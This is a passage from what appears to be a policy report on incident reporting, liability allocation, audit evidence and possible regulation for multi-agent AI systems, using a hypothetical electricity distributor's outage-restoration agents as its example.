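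NIS2 can require companies to report incidents that involve no attacker. If an agent's false figure led to a long outage across several towns, the distributor might have to report it. The Australian reporting duty concerns unauthorised access, changes or impairment, so an accidental error by an authorised agent would probably not have to be reported. In the United States, electricity companies must report certain large outages to the Department of Energy whatever the cause, such as the loss of supply to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more.

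A 24-hour deadline leaves no time to replay the evening's events and establish which agents contributed to them, so the first report should state what happened on the network, what the agents were doing and what remains unknown.

### Who answers for what

As provider, the distributor needs information that only its model supplier has. The Omnibus requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools to agree in writing on what information, access and help the provider will receive. This requirement exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose AI models.

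A separate rule applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly prohibited this change. The distributor should therefore read the provider's terms before building anything, because such a prohibition would remove this help and might make the planned use a breach of contract.

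Suppose the distributor had hired a software company, the integrator, to build and sell it the restoration system. The integrator would then normally be the provider, and the distributor the deployer. Responsibility for preventing particular failures might be divided as follows.

| Failure | Who answers first | What others should have done |
|---|---|---|
| A cable's rating is missing from the records | Distributor | The integrator should have made the system handle blanks |
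| The summariser's prompt lets it estimate missing ratings | Integrator | The distributor should have tested incomplete records |
| The checker reads only the planner's source | Integrator | The distributor should have questioned the design before accepting it |
| The model changes without the promised notice | Model supplier | The integrator should have used a dated version, and the distributor a daily test |
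| A tired engineer approves a dangerous plan | Distributor, which sets the workload | The integrator should have made the danger visible on the screen |

This division of responsibility is for planning, and a court might allocate liability differently. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of a defective product or component without proving negligence. A court considers the foreseeable effects of other products used with a product when deciding whether it is defective, so a supplier cannot assume that only its own component's behaviour matters.

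Model suppliers also have duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An EU code of practice for suppliers of general-purpose models divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

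The distributor could borrow that division even though the code does not apply to it. Its board would oversee the risk and the system owner would own it. The security lead and data owner would provide support and monitoring. An auditor outside the team would provide assurance, because the system owner should not confirm that their own system is safe.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should be able to see the following evidence, and should choose some of the examples instead of accepting only those the distributor has prepared.

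- The legal classification, with the facts it depends on and the name of the person who approved it.
- The dependency map, compared with logs of what the agents read and wrote.
- The configuration baseline for a date the auditor chooses, with exact model versions.
- The real permissions of every agent's account.
- The source of one figure in an approved plan, traced back to the original record.
- Test results for the assembled system, including planted faults that several checkers missed together.
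- A list of the situations and kinds of fault that the tests did not cover.
- The share of planted errors that engineers caught during live work, on quiet days and in storms.
- Records of the latest drill in stopping the agents and working without them.
- Supplier agreements on model changes, known failures and access for testing.
- Incident reports, with the times when staff discovered each problem and notified the authorities.
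- Every departure from official guidance, with the reason and the person who accepted the risk.

### Whether multi-agent systems need rules of their own

One argument for specific rules is that, outside the AI Act, the binding regimes compared here do not mention interactions between AI systems. An operator under pressure to cut costs could test each agent only in isolation, file the results and truthfully claim that every component had passed. A rule requiring tests of the assembled system would remove that option and give auditors something definite to request.

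One argument for relying on existing law is that it already makes one organisation responsible for the result. If the distributor overloads a cable or injures a worker, it cannot defend itself by showing that each agent worked correctly alone. Rules about outcomes also still apply when technology changes, while a rule written for today's agents could soon be out of date. A regulator would also have little basis for setting a maximum error rate or requiring a particular arrangement of agents, because experiments have shown that connected agents can fail in new ways, but not how often this happens in real infrastructure.

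A separate law seems unnecessary where a single organisation controls all its agents. Regulators could add a short requirement to existing rules that operators must assess and test AI agents together when several contribute to one operational decision. They could leave the method to the operator and ask for evidence such as data on joint misses. This would cost little for a small system, and it would cover agents that the AI Act does not classify as high-risk.

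The case for new rules is stronger when agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues identify coordination gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary groups can close, but make no policy recommendations. If the distributor and its neighbours let their agents negotiate over spare capacity, no single company could test the whole system or produce all the evidence an auditor needed. A rule could require each company to share relevant logs and take part in joint tests, which the distributor could not demand on its own.
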